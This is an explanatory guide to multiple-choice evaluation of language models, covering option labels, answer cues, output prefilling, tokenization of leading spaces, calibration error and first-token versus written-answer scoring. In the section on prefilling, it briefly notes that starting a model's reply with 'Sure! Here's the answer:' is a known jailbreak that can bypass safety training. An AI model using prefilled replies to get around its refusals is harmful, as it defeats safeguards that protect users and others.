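| Scheme | Correct answer | Rest of the input |
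|---|---|---|
| Emphasis, strongest contrast | CAPITALS | small letters |
| Emphasis, natural context | CAPITALS | unchanged |
| Alternating target | aLtErNaTiNg | capitals, small letters or unchanged |
| De-emphasis | small letters | capitals, alternating or unchanged |
| All capitals | CAPITALS | CAPITALS |

The two emphasis schemes therefore mark the right answer, and a tester could not apply them without the answer key. With the strongest contrast, this hint raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 29.6% to 44.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. But Qwen2.5 7B's score fell by 6.8 points on the same test when the correct answer was in small letters and everything else alternated between capitals and small letters.

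Alternating capitals drew more of Qwen2.5 7B's attention to the right answer than full capitals did, but lowered its accuracy, perhaps because they made the words harder to process. In two models that reason before answering, the schemes typically changed accuracy by less than half a point.

Testers should write all options in the same style, because if only one is in capitals, a model may choose it for that reason. Dillitzer and colleagues did not test capitalising one wrong option on its own, so the harm from doing so is inferred from their results.

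There is still little evidence on how the case of the labels affects answers. The comparison by Rosenthal and colleagues covers mostly small models answering questions about images. Neither Ovcharov nor Nowak and colleagues tested small letters, and the study of capitalised text never changed the labels alone.

### Which labels to use and how to spot a bad set

The safest default is a capital letter with a full stop, with each option on its own line. On A-OKVQA, this format brought each of the seven models within half a point of its best score in any of the 48 formats. There are good reasons to depart from it:

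- If the options are themselves letters, such as blood groups, numbers are clearer.
- If the model writes out its answer, dashes remove the letter preference.
- If the score is to be compared with a published one, the labels and punctuation should match those of the published test.

Searching for each model's best format is rarely worth the effort. Rosenthal and colleagues chose the best format for each model on one test and used it on the other tests. Except on A-OKVQA, where this avoided the "(a)" failure, average accuracy changed by a point or less.

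It is more useful to run a few hundred questions with a second label set, keeping the options in the same order, and compare the results.

| Difference between the two label sets | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| One has a much lower valid-answer rate | the model or the marking program cannot handle the label with its punctuation |
| Both have valid answers, but one has much lower accuracy | the model prefers some labels or confuses them |
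| Accuracy is similar, but the answers fall on different places in the list | the labels change the option bias without changing the score |

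## Choosing the words that lead into the answer

A model given a list of labelled options won't necessarily reply with a label. A chat model may begin with "The correct answer is", which puts the letter too late for first-token scoring. The tester has five main choices, some of which can be combined.

| Choice | Example | Where the words go |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | the prompt ends after the last option | – |
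| Partial cue | "Answer:" | end of the prompt |
| Full cue | "The correct option is:" | end of the prompt |
| Letter-only instruction | "Reply with only the letter of the correct option." | in the prompt |
| Prefilled cue | "The correct option is:" | start of the model's reply |

In a chat model, template markers follow the prompt, so only a prefilled cue stands directly before the answer.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which tests models on questions about images, combines an instruction with a partial cue: "Respond with only the letter of the correct option. Do not explain. Answer:".

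The instruction has to specify the form of the answer. The usual V\*Bench instruction is to select the correct answer, which could mean the option's letter or its text. Rosenthal and colleagues replaced it with an instruction that lists the permitted labels and forbids brackets, colons and full stops. With this instruction and options labelled in the style "A.", all seven of their models gave a valid label on every A-OKVQA question, without any cue.

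### Two ways the first token can mislead

A cue should prevent two failures. The first is a reply that doesn't start with a label. If the model starts with "I believe the answer is A", the first token is "I", and first-token scoring has to rely on the small probabilities left for A, B, C and D. Those may be a poor guide to the answer the model was going to give.

In the other failure, the first token matches an option label but is just an ordinary word. The reply "A possible answer could be C" begins with the word "A", so a program that reads only the first token records A instead of C. The valid-answer rate can't reveal this error, because A counts as a valid answer. The same error can occur with Roman numeral labels when a reply begins with the pronoun "I".

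A full cue such as "The correct option is:" makes both failures less likely, because a label is the natural next token and an "A" is unlikely to start a new sentence.

### Eight chat models with and without a prefilled cue

Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of prefilling for this purpose in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*. They took the idea from research on attacks, where starting a model's reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" can lead it to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

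They ran eight open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 tests of knowledge, reading, common sense, mathematics and logic. Each model answered in three conditions:

- **No prefilling:** the prompt contained a general instruction, the question and the options, and the reply was empty.
- **Instruction:** the prompt also asked the model to answer only with one of the listed options.
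- **Prefilled cue:** the reply began "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:".

In all three, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the labels. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and the average change across all 14 tests. The averages for the instruction are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | MMLU, no prefilling | MMLU, instruction | MMLU, prefilled cue | 14 tests, instruction | 14 tests, prefilled cue |
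|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 63.7% | 68.4% | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 68.9% | 68.3% | 69.1% | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | 52.4% | +8.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.9% | 70.2% | 72.1% | +23.1 | +25.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 57.5% | 55.9% | 58.8% | −4.0 | +3.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 62.1% | 57.0% | 63.9% | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.1% | 58.1% | 66.0% | −4.1 | +3.0 |
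| Phi-4 14B | 76.4% | 78.8% | 79.7% | +3.7 | +7.3 |

The prefilled cue raised 100 of the 112 scores and lowered seven. Six of the seven fell by at most 2.2 points, but Gemma 7B's score on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The instruction lowered the same score to 65.7%.

Prefilling beat the instruction on average for every model, but not on every test. On MC-TACO, which asks about the timing of events, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.7% with the instruction and 82.5% with the prefilled cue. Cappelletti and her co-authors did not report results for using both, so it is unclear whether the cue still helps when the prompt already has a good instruction.

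The instruction also had some odd effects. It lowered six models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, by 11 to 30 points, but changed no model's score on MathQA by more than 0.1. Asking a model to answer with a listed option should not make easy science questions so much harder. Prefilling outperformed this instruction, but it may not outperform a better-written one.

Prefilling also improved calibration in the four models for which the paper reports it. The researchers sorted predictions by confidence into groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The average gap shrank for all four models on all four tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, it fell from 0.206 to 0.129.

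### Other wordings of the cue

The paper's supplement repeats the experiment with ten full cues, from "I choose:" to sentences of more than 20 words. The wording made little difference on MMLU, where the standard deviation across the ten cues was between 0.2 and 0.9 points for every model.

The wording mattered more on some other tests. On Moral Stories, the standard deviation was 9.0 points for Mistral Nemo and 7.1 for Gemma 7B. Gemma 7B averaged 70.4% with the ten cues, recovering nearly half of what it lost with the default cue. The paper gives no scores for individual wordings, so testers can't use it to choose among them.

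The supplement's results for Phi-4 and Zephyr have probably been swapped in one of the tables. Phi-4's score on RACE, a reading test, is 73.4% with the default cue but averages 87.2% across all ten cues, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Those numbers are incompatible because the default is one of the ten. Zephyr's numbers are almost the reverse, 87.3% with the default and 73.4% on average, and the same pattern appears on ARC-Easy and LogiQA. The paper's example of a 5.8-point gain for Phi-4 from other wordings on LogiQA is therefore unreliable. Correcting the swap would change these two models' averages in the table above by less than two points.

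All ten wordings are full cues, so the experiment shows that a full cue in the reply works better than an empty reply, but it doesn't show whether a full cue works better than a prefilled "Answer:".

### How often the first token is a label

Cappelletti and colleagues also counted how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was a label. Here are the valid-answer rates for MMLU and Social IQa, a test about everyday social situations.

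| Valid-answer rate, no prefilling → prefilled cue | MMLU | Social IQa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% → 99.3% | 69.6% → 99.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% → 97.0% | 90.9% → 99.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0% → 56.4% | 0.0% → 98.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 99.2% | 0.0% → 95.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 65.8% → 89.9% | 80.5% → 86.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 37.1% → 55.3% | 94.3% → 71.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% → 61.9% | 56.5% → 53.9% |
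| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% → 41.2% | 35.7% → 93.3% |

Both Gemma models scored zero without prefilling because they always began with "The". The cue replaced this opening, so the natural next token was the answer letter.

The cue worked less well for other models. With it, Phi-4 still gave a valid first token on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, and Ministral's rate on Social IQa fell by almost 23 points. The cue ended with a colon and a space. The trailing space can change the next token, so a different ending might have worked better for some models.

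A low valid-answer rate is a reason to check a model's accuracy scores, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong. Without prefilling, Phi-4 had a valid first token on 10.7% of MMLU questions, yet its most probable letter was right 76.4% of the time. Gemma 2's most probable letter was right only 33.9% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

Gemma 2's rise to 72.1% also shows that the cue not only made letters more probable but changed which letter was most probable on some questions. The scoring ignored "The" in both conditions, so if the cue had multiplied the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor, the most probable letter on every question, and therefore the score, would have stayed the same.

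The researchers used an indirect measure of how often an "A" counted as an answer was really the article "A". After a letter that is an answer, the next token is usually a full stop or an end marker, whereas almost any noun or adjective can follow the article. They counted the different second tokens that followed a valid label and divided this number by the valid-answer rate. Multiplying their result by that rate gives about 42 different second tokens for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU without prefilling and about five with it, even though ten times as many first tokens were valid with prefilling. This fits the idea that fewer of the letters were parts of sentences, but the researchers did not check the sentences.

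### Validity, accuracy and label preference in one example

A cue can change whether the first token is a label, whether the most probable label is correct, and whether the model is biased toward a particular letter. Testing the options in only one order can make the last two effects hard to tell apart.

In a hypothetical example based on the earlier question about liquid metals, a chat model gives mercury slightly more weight than gallium, 40 to 36, with 5 for tin and 4 for zinc. Without a cue, it puts only 8% of its probability on the option letters and most of the rest on "The". It also gives the letter A 1.5 times its proper weight, perhaps because "A" can begin a sentence. Three invented cues raise the letters' share to 95% but differ in their effect on the preference for A.

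| | Gallium at A, mercury at B | Top letter | Mercury at A, gallium at B | Top letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | A 4.2%, B 3.1% | A, gallium | A 4.6%, B 2.7% | A, mercury |
| Cue that keeps the preference for A | A 49.8%, B 36.9% | A, gallium | A 54.3%, B 32.6% | A, mercury |
| Cue that removes the preference | A 40.2%, B 44.7% | B, mercury | A 44.7%, B 40.2% | A, mercury |
| Cue that creates an equal preference for B | A 32.6%, B 54.3% | B, mercury | A 36.9%, B 49.8% | B, gallium |

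The cue that keeps the preference for A makes the first token valid without changing any answer. The cue that removes the preference makes the model right in both orders. The cue that creates a preference for B looks just as good if the tester only uses the order with mercury at B, and it gives mercury a higher probability. But the model is wrong after the swap, so its accuracy over both orders is no better than without a cue.

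Cappelletti and colleagues measured validity and accuracy but not label preference. Their cue may have raised Gemma 2's score by weakening a preference for one letter, by helping the model connect letters with options, or both. A cue could plausibly change a label preference because it changes which words are likely to come next.

A direct test would be to ask the same questions in every rotation, with and without the cue, and compare how often the model picks each letter. None of the experiments in this section makes this comparison, so a tester who changes the cue should measure the option bias again.

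### More probability on the options, but not always more right answers

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a prompt that puts more probability on the permitted answers necessarily gives a better measurement. They varied the prompt format and the number of solved examples for six older models, and compared the total probability of all the options with accuracy.

The relationship between accuracy and the total probability on the answer options depended on the model. On MMLU, the rank correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, and −0.84 for curie, a base version of GPT-3. For curie, the prompts that put the most probability on the options tended to give the lowest accuracy.

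They also measured the effects of the question and the list of options separately. Averaged over models on MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the options' total probability from 0% to 67%, while accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, so a model can learn from the list which answers are permitted even when it can't identify the right one. Adding the question raised the total probability by only 3 points but accuracy by 12.

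Wiegreffe and her co-authors also worked out when the remaining probability is too small to matter. It can't change the answer if

1 − total probability of the options < P(top option) − P(second option)

If the remaining probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options, the second option could not catch up even if it received all of it. In the invented example with gallium at A, the cue that keeps the preference for A meets this condition, since 5% of the probability is left over and the gap between A and B is about 13 points. The answer is still gallium. Meeting the condition means that replies starting with other tokens could not have changed the result, but it does not rule out a label preference or a lack of knowledge.

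These findings are compatible with those on prefilling. Wiegreffe and colleagues changed the cue's wording along with the rest of the format, so their results don't isolate the cue's effect. Four of their six models were base models or an early instruction-tuned one. Cappelletti and colleagues tested later chat models, which tend to start with a preamble, so a cue has more to correct.

One of their results is useful for testing base models. When the prompt had lettered options, one solved example and the partial cue "Answer:", all six models put nearly all their probability on the letters, so a longer cue could have added almost nothing to the probability of a valid answer.

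### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Some of models' apparent sensitivity to wording may come from prompts that never state the task. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) call such prompts underspecified in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the permitted answers, using three Llama models in base and chat versions.

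| Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, first-token scoring | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, average accuracy | 43.6% | 57.0% |
| Base model, standard deviation across prompts | 14.4 points | 0.6 points |
| Chat model, average accuracy | 51.2% | 68.9% |
| Chat model, standard deviation across prompts | 20.7 points | 0.7 points |

The choice among the ten prompts hardly mattered when the instructions were clear. Solved examples had a similar effect. When the prompts were minimal, adding two examples for each permitted answer raised the chat model's average to 66.7% and cut the standard deviation to 2.4 points.

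The chat model in the table received its prompts without the chat template. When Pecher and colleagues added the template to the minimal prompts, first-token accuracy was 47.8%, while the written replies were right 68.6% of the time. One would expect this gap if the model could answer many of the questions but began its replies with words other than the answer.

Instructions did not help on every task. On AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, all three base models had lower first-token accuracy with instructions than with minimal prompts. The permitted answers are words such as "sports", so the result may not apply to option letters, but it is a reason to test an instruction on a few hundred questions before relying on it.

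Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical explanation of why two prompts with the same meaning can give different probabilities. A model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and changes this list from layer to layer. For two similar prompts with representations h₁ and h₂, the difference in the log probability of the right answer has an approximate upper limit:

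|log P₁ − log P₂| ≤ (size of the gradient at h₁) × (distance between h₁ and h₂)

The gradient measures how much the log probability changes when the representation changes slightly. The distance between prompts with the same meaning grew across the layers of Llama 3.2 3B, from almost 0 to about 70. If the model had brought these prompts close together, the limit would be near zero, and the wording could hardly matter.

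A high limit allows a large difference but doesn't prove that there is one. Liu and Chu found more direct evidence by forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the models' sensitivity to wording. They also found that the template around a question typically influenced the models' raw scores more than the question itself did. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

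### When the reply cannot be prefilled

A tester who runs an open model can prefill its reply, because the tester's own program builds the whole string that the model continues. With a commercial model, the provider's software adds the template, so the tester can prefill only if that software accepts a conversation that ends in an unfinished reply. Providers have a reason to refuse, since prefilling can also get around a model's safety training.

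Support can differ between providers and between versions of one model, so the documentation to check is that of the exact version under test. A short trial is still worthwhile, because a request can go through without the model continuing the text. The tester can prefill "The capital of France is Par" and look at what comes back:

- "is" means that the model continued the reply, so prefilling works.
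- A new sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", means that the software treated the cue as a finished message.
- An error message means that the provider does not accept prefilled replies for this model.

Prefilling is also unsuitable for a model that should reason before it answers. It is of little use when the provider does not supply token probabilities, because the tester then has to read the written reply anyway.

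In all these cases, the best substitute is an instruction that lists the permitted labels and specifies the exact form of the answer. If the model still adds a preamble, a few solved examples can show it the form. The tester can also let the model write freely and ask for the letter alone on the last line. The result then doesn't depend on the first token, though the written answer may differ from the one that first-token scoring would have recorded.

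Some software can force a model to give a valid answer. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) uses a program called guidance, which blocks every continuation except the listed options. The valid-answer rate is then always 100%, so it can't be used to judge the prompt. Blocking "The" would not have helped Gemma 2 on MMLU, because its accuracy of 33.9% was already based on comparing only the letters. A tester who restricts the output should first run some questions without the restriction.

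### Which cue to use and how to check it

For a base model, "Answer:" after a few solved examples is normally enough. For an open chat model with first-token scoring, the evidence best supports putting a full cue in the model's reply. An instruction to give only the letter takes little effort to add and may also help. For a commercial model, it is more practical to give a precise instruction and read the answer from the written reply.

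Anyone using first-token scoring should report the valid-answer rate with every accuracy figure. If that rate is low, the tokens the model gave instead of labels usually show why.

| Most common first token that is not a label | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| "The", "I" or "Based" | the model starts with a preamble | a full cue in the reply |
| the first word of an option | the prompt doesn't ask for a label | an instruction that lists the labels |
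| a space, a bracket or an asterisk | the label comes one token later or in another form | a different ending for the cue, or a different token to score |
| a marker that opens a reasoning block | the model reasons before it answers | reading the answer after the reasoning |

A high rate doesn't rule out the false "A" or the label preference. The tester can check for both by running a few hundred questions with two different full cues and the options in at least two orders. If one cue produces many more A's than the other in both orders, its score depends partly on where the right answers are placed.

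## Deciding which token to score: spaces, brackets and capitals

In first-token scoring, the tester must choose whether to score the bare letter or the letter with a space before it. The token that naturally comes next depends on the last character of the prompt, as D in Llama 3.1 shows.

| End of the prompt | Natural next token for the answer D | Token number |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | the space and the letter together, " D" | 423 |
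| "Answer: " | the letter alone, "D" | 35 |

The two prompts look the same on screen, so it is easy to pair one with the wrong answer token. A program that looks up token 35 after "Answer:" measures the probability of the text "Answer:D", which hardly anyone writes.

### The case for each convention

In an ordinary list of options, each letter starts a new line, so the list contains the token "D" without a space. If the program scores that same token, the model only has to repeat it from the prompt. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense illustrate this argument with Llama 3.1's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens. Identical tokens have a similarity of 1, while the "D" in the list has a similarity of about 0.3 to the bare letters A, B and C. Its similarity is about 0.6 to " D" and 0.2 to the other letters with a space. The bare letters are therefore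 easier to tell apart. Santurkar and colleagues scored the bare letters in a 2023 study of models' opinions.

The argument for scoring " D" is that tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it. The model receives "Answer: D" as "Answer", ":" and " D", so a separate space followed by a bare letter is an unusual sequence. The creators of MMLU scored the letter with its space, and so did Zheng and colleagues.

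The LM Evaluation Harness, a testing program from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, follows the same rule. Its *lm base class* counts the space between prompt and answer as part of the scored text. The program inserts that space by default, and EleutherAI's *Your First Task* warns testers not to add another.

Gu and colleagues wanted the advantages of both conventions, so their *OLMES* standard also puts a space before each label in the list. The list and the answer then contain the same token, " D".

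### Fifteen models scored both ways

 

*Mind the Gap* evaluated 15 open models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on six tests, once with each convention. The cue came at the end of the prompt for base models and was prefilled in the reply for chat models. The table shows the MMLU results for seven of the models. The last two columns give the calibration error, explained below, where lower is better.

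| MMLU | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Gain in points | Error, "D" | Error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47% | 63.93% | +2.46 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31% | 82.60% | +0.29 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25% | 57.95% | +1.70 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.43% | 57.77% | +0.34 | 20.34 | 20.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.17% | 60.28% | +0.11 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
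| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93% | 83.24% | +1.31 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.82% | 74.62% | +1.80 | 2.95 | 1.95 |

Scoring the space together with the letter raised all 15 MMLU scores, by about one point on average. It also moved Qwen 2.5 72B into first place, ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which led when only the letter was scored.

The researchers checked the differences with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that a model gets right under one convention and wrong under the other. The test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a split at least this uneven. The gain was statistically significant for 13 models, but some significant gains were small, such as about 41 of 14,042 questions for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

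On the other five tests, 74 of 75 scores rose and one stayed the same. In the paper's results table, the largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where its score rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. The paper's text places this gain on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a description continues, but the table shows that score rising only from 76.7% to 78.0%.

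### Brackets, numbers and solved examples

The researchers then varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU.

| Prompt | Space scored separately | Space scored with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.47% | 63.93% |
| Labels in brackets, "(A)" | 62.07% | 64.18% |
| Numbers as labels | 62.21% | 62.21% |
| Space before each label in the list | 61.89% | 63.25% |
| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% |
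| Options shuffled, average of five orders | 61.53% | 63.37% |
| Five solved examples | 63.90% | 65.78% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 69.64% | 70.11% |

Brackets made little difference to the gain, but they affect which token the tester should score, because the first token of the answer may be the bracket alone or the bracket with the letter. Ending the prompt with an open bracket makes the letter the next token, but if the vocabulary has a single token for "(A", this splits the text as unnaturally as a trailing space does.

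With numbers, the two scores are identical. Llama 3.1 always splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the scored token and everything before it are the same under both conventions. A tester who uses numbers with this model should end the prompt in a space, because otherwise the next token will be the space instead of the answer.

The choice of token can also distort a comparison of labels. Number labels come out 0.7 points ahead of letters if the program scores the bare letter, but 1.7 points behind if it scores the letter with its space.

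The row with a space before each label tests the argument for matching tokens. If matching mattered most, adding the space should have helped scoring with " D", which now appears in the list, and hurt scoring with "D", which no longer does. Instead, " D" did worse and "D" did better, although both changes were under one point and come from a single model. The more natural split of the text better explains the gain.

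The difference in accuracy was no longer significant after step-by-step reasoning, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the answer. The gain was 2.3 to 4.3 points in Spanish, German, French, Hindi and Chinese.

*Mind the Gap* concludes that the space matters more than the order of the options. This holds for the model's overall accuracy, which varied by about one point when the options were reordered, but it may not hold for individual answers.

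### Expected calibration error

The error in the first table is the expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The researchers sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and calculated

error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right, a gap of 10 points. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 55% and gets 60% right, a gap of 5 points. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points.

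Scoring the space together with the letter lowered the error for 12 of the 15 models on MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 2.58 to 0.50 points. The choice of token did not help Gemma 3 4B Instruct, whose error stayed above 20 points, far above its base version's.

A model can have a low calibration error without answering better than chance. If it guesses at random among four options and gives each a probability of 25%, it is perfectly calibrated. GPT Neo's calibration error fell from 12.00 to 4.05 points while its accuracy stayed near 24%, about the level of random guessing.

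The result also depends on how confidence is defined. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) distinguishes the raw probability of the chosen letter from its share of the probability on all the letters. If the model chooses B with a probability of 30%, and the four letters together have 40%, the raw confidence is 30% and the normalised confidence is 75%. *Mind the Gap* uses the normalised form, which does not show how much probability is on tokens that are not labels.

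### When one answer has several written forms

The problem grows when the answers are words. A model can begin a positive reply with "yes", "Yes" or " Yes", and each may be a separate token. Suppose a model gives "Yes" 25%, "yes" 20%, "No" 35% and "no" 3%. Adding the forms of each answer makes the result yes, by 45% to 38%, but counting only the most likely form of each makes it no, by 35% to 25%.

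| Rule | Yes | No | Recorded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small letters only | 20% | 3% | yes |
| Capitalised form only | 25% | 35% | no |
| Highest form of each answer | 25% | 35% | no |
| Sum of the forms | 45% | 38% | yes |

Scoring each option by its most probable form, such as the letter with or without a space, gives the answer the model would write if the program always picked the most probable token. Adding the probabilities of an option's forms gives the answer the model would write most often if the program sampled tokens by their probabilities. Researchers use both rules. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), in which a model guesses a secret word, takes the higher of the probabilities with and without a space. *Oops, Wait* (2026), a study of words such as "wait" in models' reasoning, adds the probabilities of the different forms.

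For option letters, it is reasonable to combine "A" and " A", but adding "a" would also count replies that begin with the article.

Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026), in *RAMP*, tested how much such rules matter for models that answer questions about images. They used 500 questions from POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, and read the answers in four ways:

- Bare: the program compares the tokens "yes" and "no".
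- Highest form: it takes the most probable single-token form of each answer.
- Lettered: the prompt lists "A. yes" and "B. no", and the program compares the letters.
- Reversed: the same, with "no" at A and "yes" at B.

| Accuracy on POPE | Bare | Highest form | Lettered | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-256M | 71.8% | 75.0% | 51.6% | 44.6% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 82.2% | 81.2% | 60.0% | 60.4% |
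| TinyLLaVA-1.1B | 82.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 85.2% | 86.6% | 87.0% | 86.0% |

The first two columns use the same prompt and probabilities, so only the scoring rule differs. Including more forms raised the scores of two models and lowered those of two others. The lettered prompts also change the wording and introduce option bias, so their lower scores can't be attributed to the choice of token alone.

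Capitals had large effects on the small models' accuracy. A further experiment combined four prompt wordings with different sets of answer tokens. One capitalised condition lowered SmolVLM-256M's accuracy by 10.2 points with bare scoring, and another lowered TinyLLaVA's by 17.2 points even though the program used the highest-scoring form of each answer token. No combination changed Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by more than 2 points.

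Accuracy can stay almost the same even when many answers change. On 104 yes-or-no questions about charts, switching from bare tokens to letters raised SmolVLM-500M's score by only one percentage point, but 40 answers went from wrong to right and 39 from right to wrong. In an earlier run on POPE, SmolVLM-256M changed 401 of 500 answers when the options were reversed, because it chose the same letter both times on those questions. Qwen2.5-VL changed seven of 487.

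Switching from bare to lettered scoring also affected calibration, raising the expected calibration error from 22.1 to 40.9 points for SmolVLM-256M and lowering it from 6.5 to 5.0 for Qwen2.5-VL. All four models are small, and the largest was the least sensitive, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

Some answers take more than one token however they are written. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) uses the labels SUPPORTS and REFUTES, which its Llama models split into three and two tokens respectively. The study sums the log probabilities of all the tokens in each label because, in rare cases, the most probable first token belongs to the less probable label.

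### Printing the tokens before the run

A tester can catch most of these errors by printing the last tokens of the prompt and the tokens that each answer adds. With Hugging Face's software, and with the model's tokenizer loaded as `tok`, a few lines are enough:

```python
ids = tok.encode(prompt, add_special_tokens=False)
print([(i, tok.decode([i])) for i in ids[-4:]])
for answer in [" A", " B", " C", " D"]:
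    full = tok.encode(prompt + answer, add_special_tokens=False)
    print(repr(answer), full[:len(ids)] == ids, full[len(ids):])
```

For Llama 3.1 and a prompt that ends in "Answer:", the line for " D" should show `True` and `[423]`. The tester should compare these numbers with the ones the marking program looks up.

| What the printout shows | Likely problem | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| the prompt ends in a space and the answer starts with one | a double space | remove the space from the prompt |
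| the prompt ends in a colon, but the program scores bare letters | the program measures "Answer:D" | score the letter with its space |
| `False` | the answer merges with the end of the prompt | move the space or bracket into the answer |
| an answer adds two tokens | the first token may be only a space or part of a word | put the space in the prompt, or score the whole answer |

The check has to use the final prompt, after the software has added the chat template. EleutherAI's guide to chat templates explains that its program drops the default space when the template is on, so the same test scores "D" instead of " D". The check must also use the model's own tokenizer. Otherwise, as NVIDIA's *Tokenizer Alignment* warns, the program scores the wrong token IDs and the result is meaningless.

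EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* recommends printing the prompts with its program's `--write_out` option when scores look wrong. The printed text may not reveal a trailing space, so the token numbers are still worth checking.

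## Scoring the first letter or the written answer

Even when the program scores the right token, the most probable letter can differ from the option given in the model's written reply.

### Why the two answers can differ

Suppose a chat model tends to open its replies with "Sure". These are invented probabilities for the question about liquid metals, where A is gallium and B is mercury.

| Point in the reply | A | B | C | D | Most probable token |
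|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reply | 4% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | "Sure" |
| After "Sure! The correct option is" | 15% | 80% | 3% | 2% | "B" |

First-token scoring uses the first row and records A. If the program rescales the four letters to sum to 100%, A gets 57%, which looks like a fairly confident answer. But the model chooses B in its written reply, because the words it writes before the letter affect its choice. First-token scoring also records an option when the model refuses to choose one in its written reply.

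*MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, points out that both methods give the same answer if the most probable first token is a label and the program always picks the most probable token. The exception is a reply that contradicts itself, for example by naming A and then giving the text of option B.

### Mismatch rates in older chat models

Testers adopted probability scoring partly because it needs little computation, but *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) found that its results matched models' written answers poorly. Two papers from the same year measured how often the two methods disagreed on individual questions. The models they tested are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

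In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models on MMLU and on 414 opinion questions. For MMLU, they told the models to give only a single letter. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which scoring the first letter and scoring the written answer give different answers.

| MMLU | Mismatch rate | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
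| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

Much of the disagreement between the two methods does not show up in accuracy. For Mistral 7B v0.1, the first letter and the written answer differed on 15.1% of questions, but the two methods gave accuracy scores within one point of each other. On the opinion questions, the two differed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model often refused to answer.

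In *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested Gemma 7B, whose first-token and written answers differed 56.8% of the time. It scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers. Gemma usually began its responses with "Answer:", which made the letter the third token, and the Llama 2 models began theirs with a space. Scoring the token where the letter appeared made the answers slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written ones.

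### Written answers after reordering

*Look at the Text* also measured how much the answers varied when the options were in different orders. It used entropy, calculated from the share of runs in which the model chose each option:

H = −Σ P(option) × log₂ P(option)

The entropy is 0 if the model chooses the same option every time and 1 if it divides its answers equally between two options.

| | Mismatch rate | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
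|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

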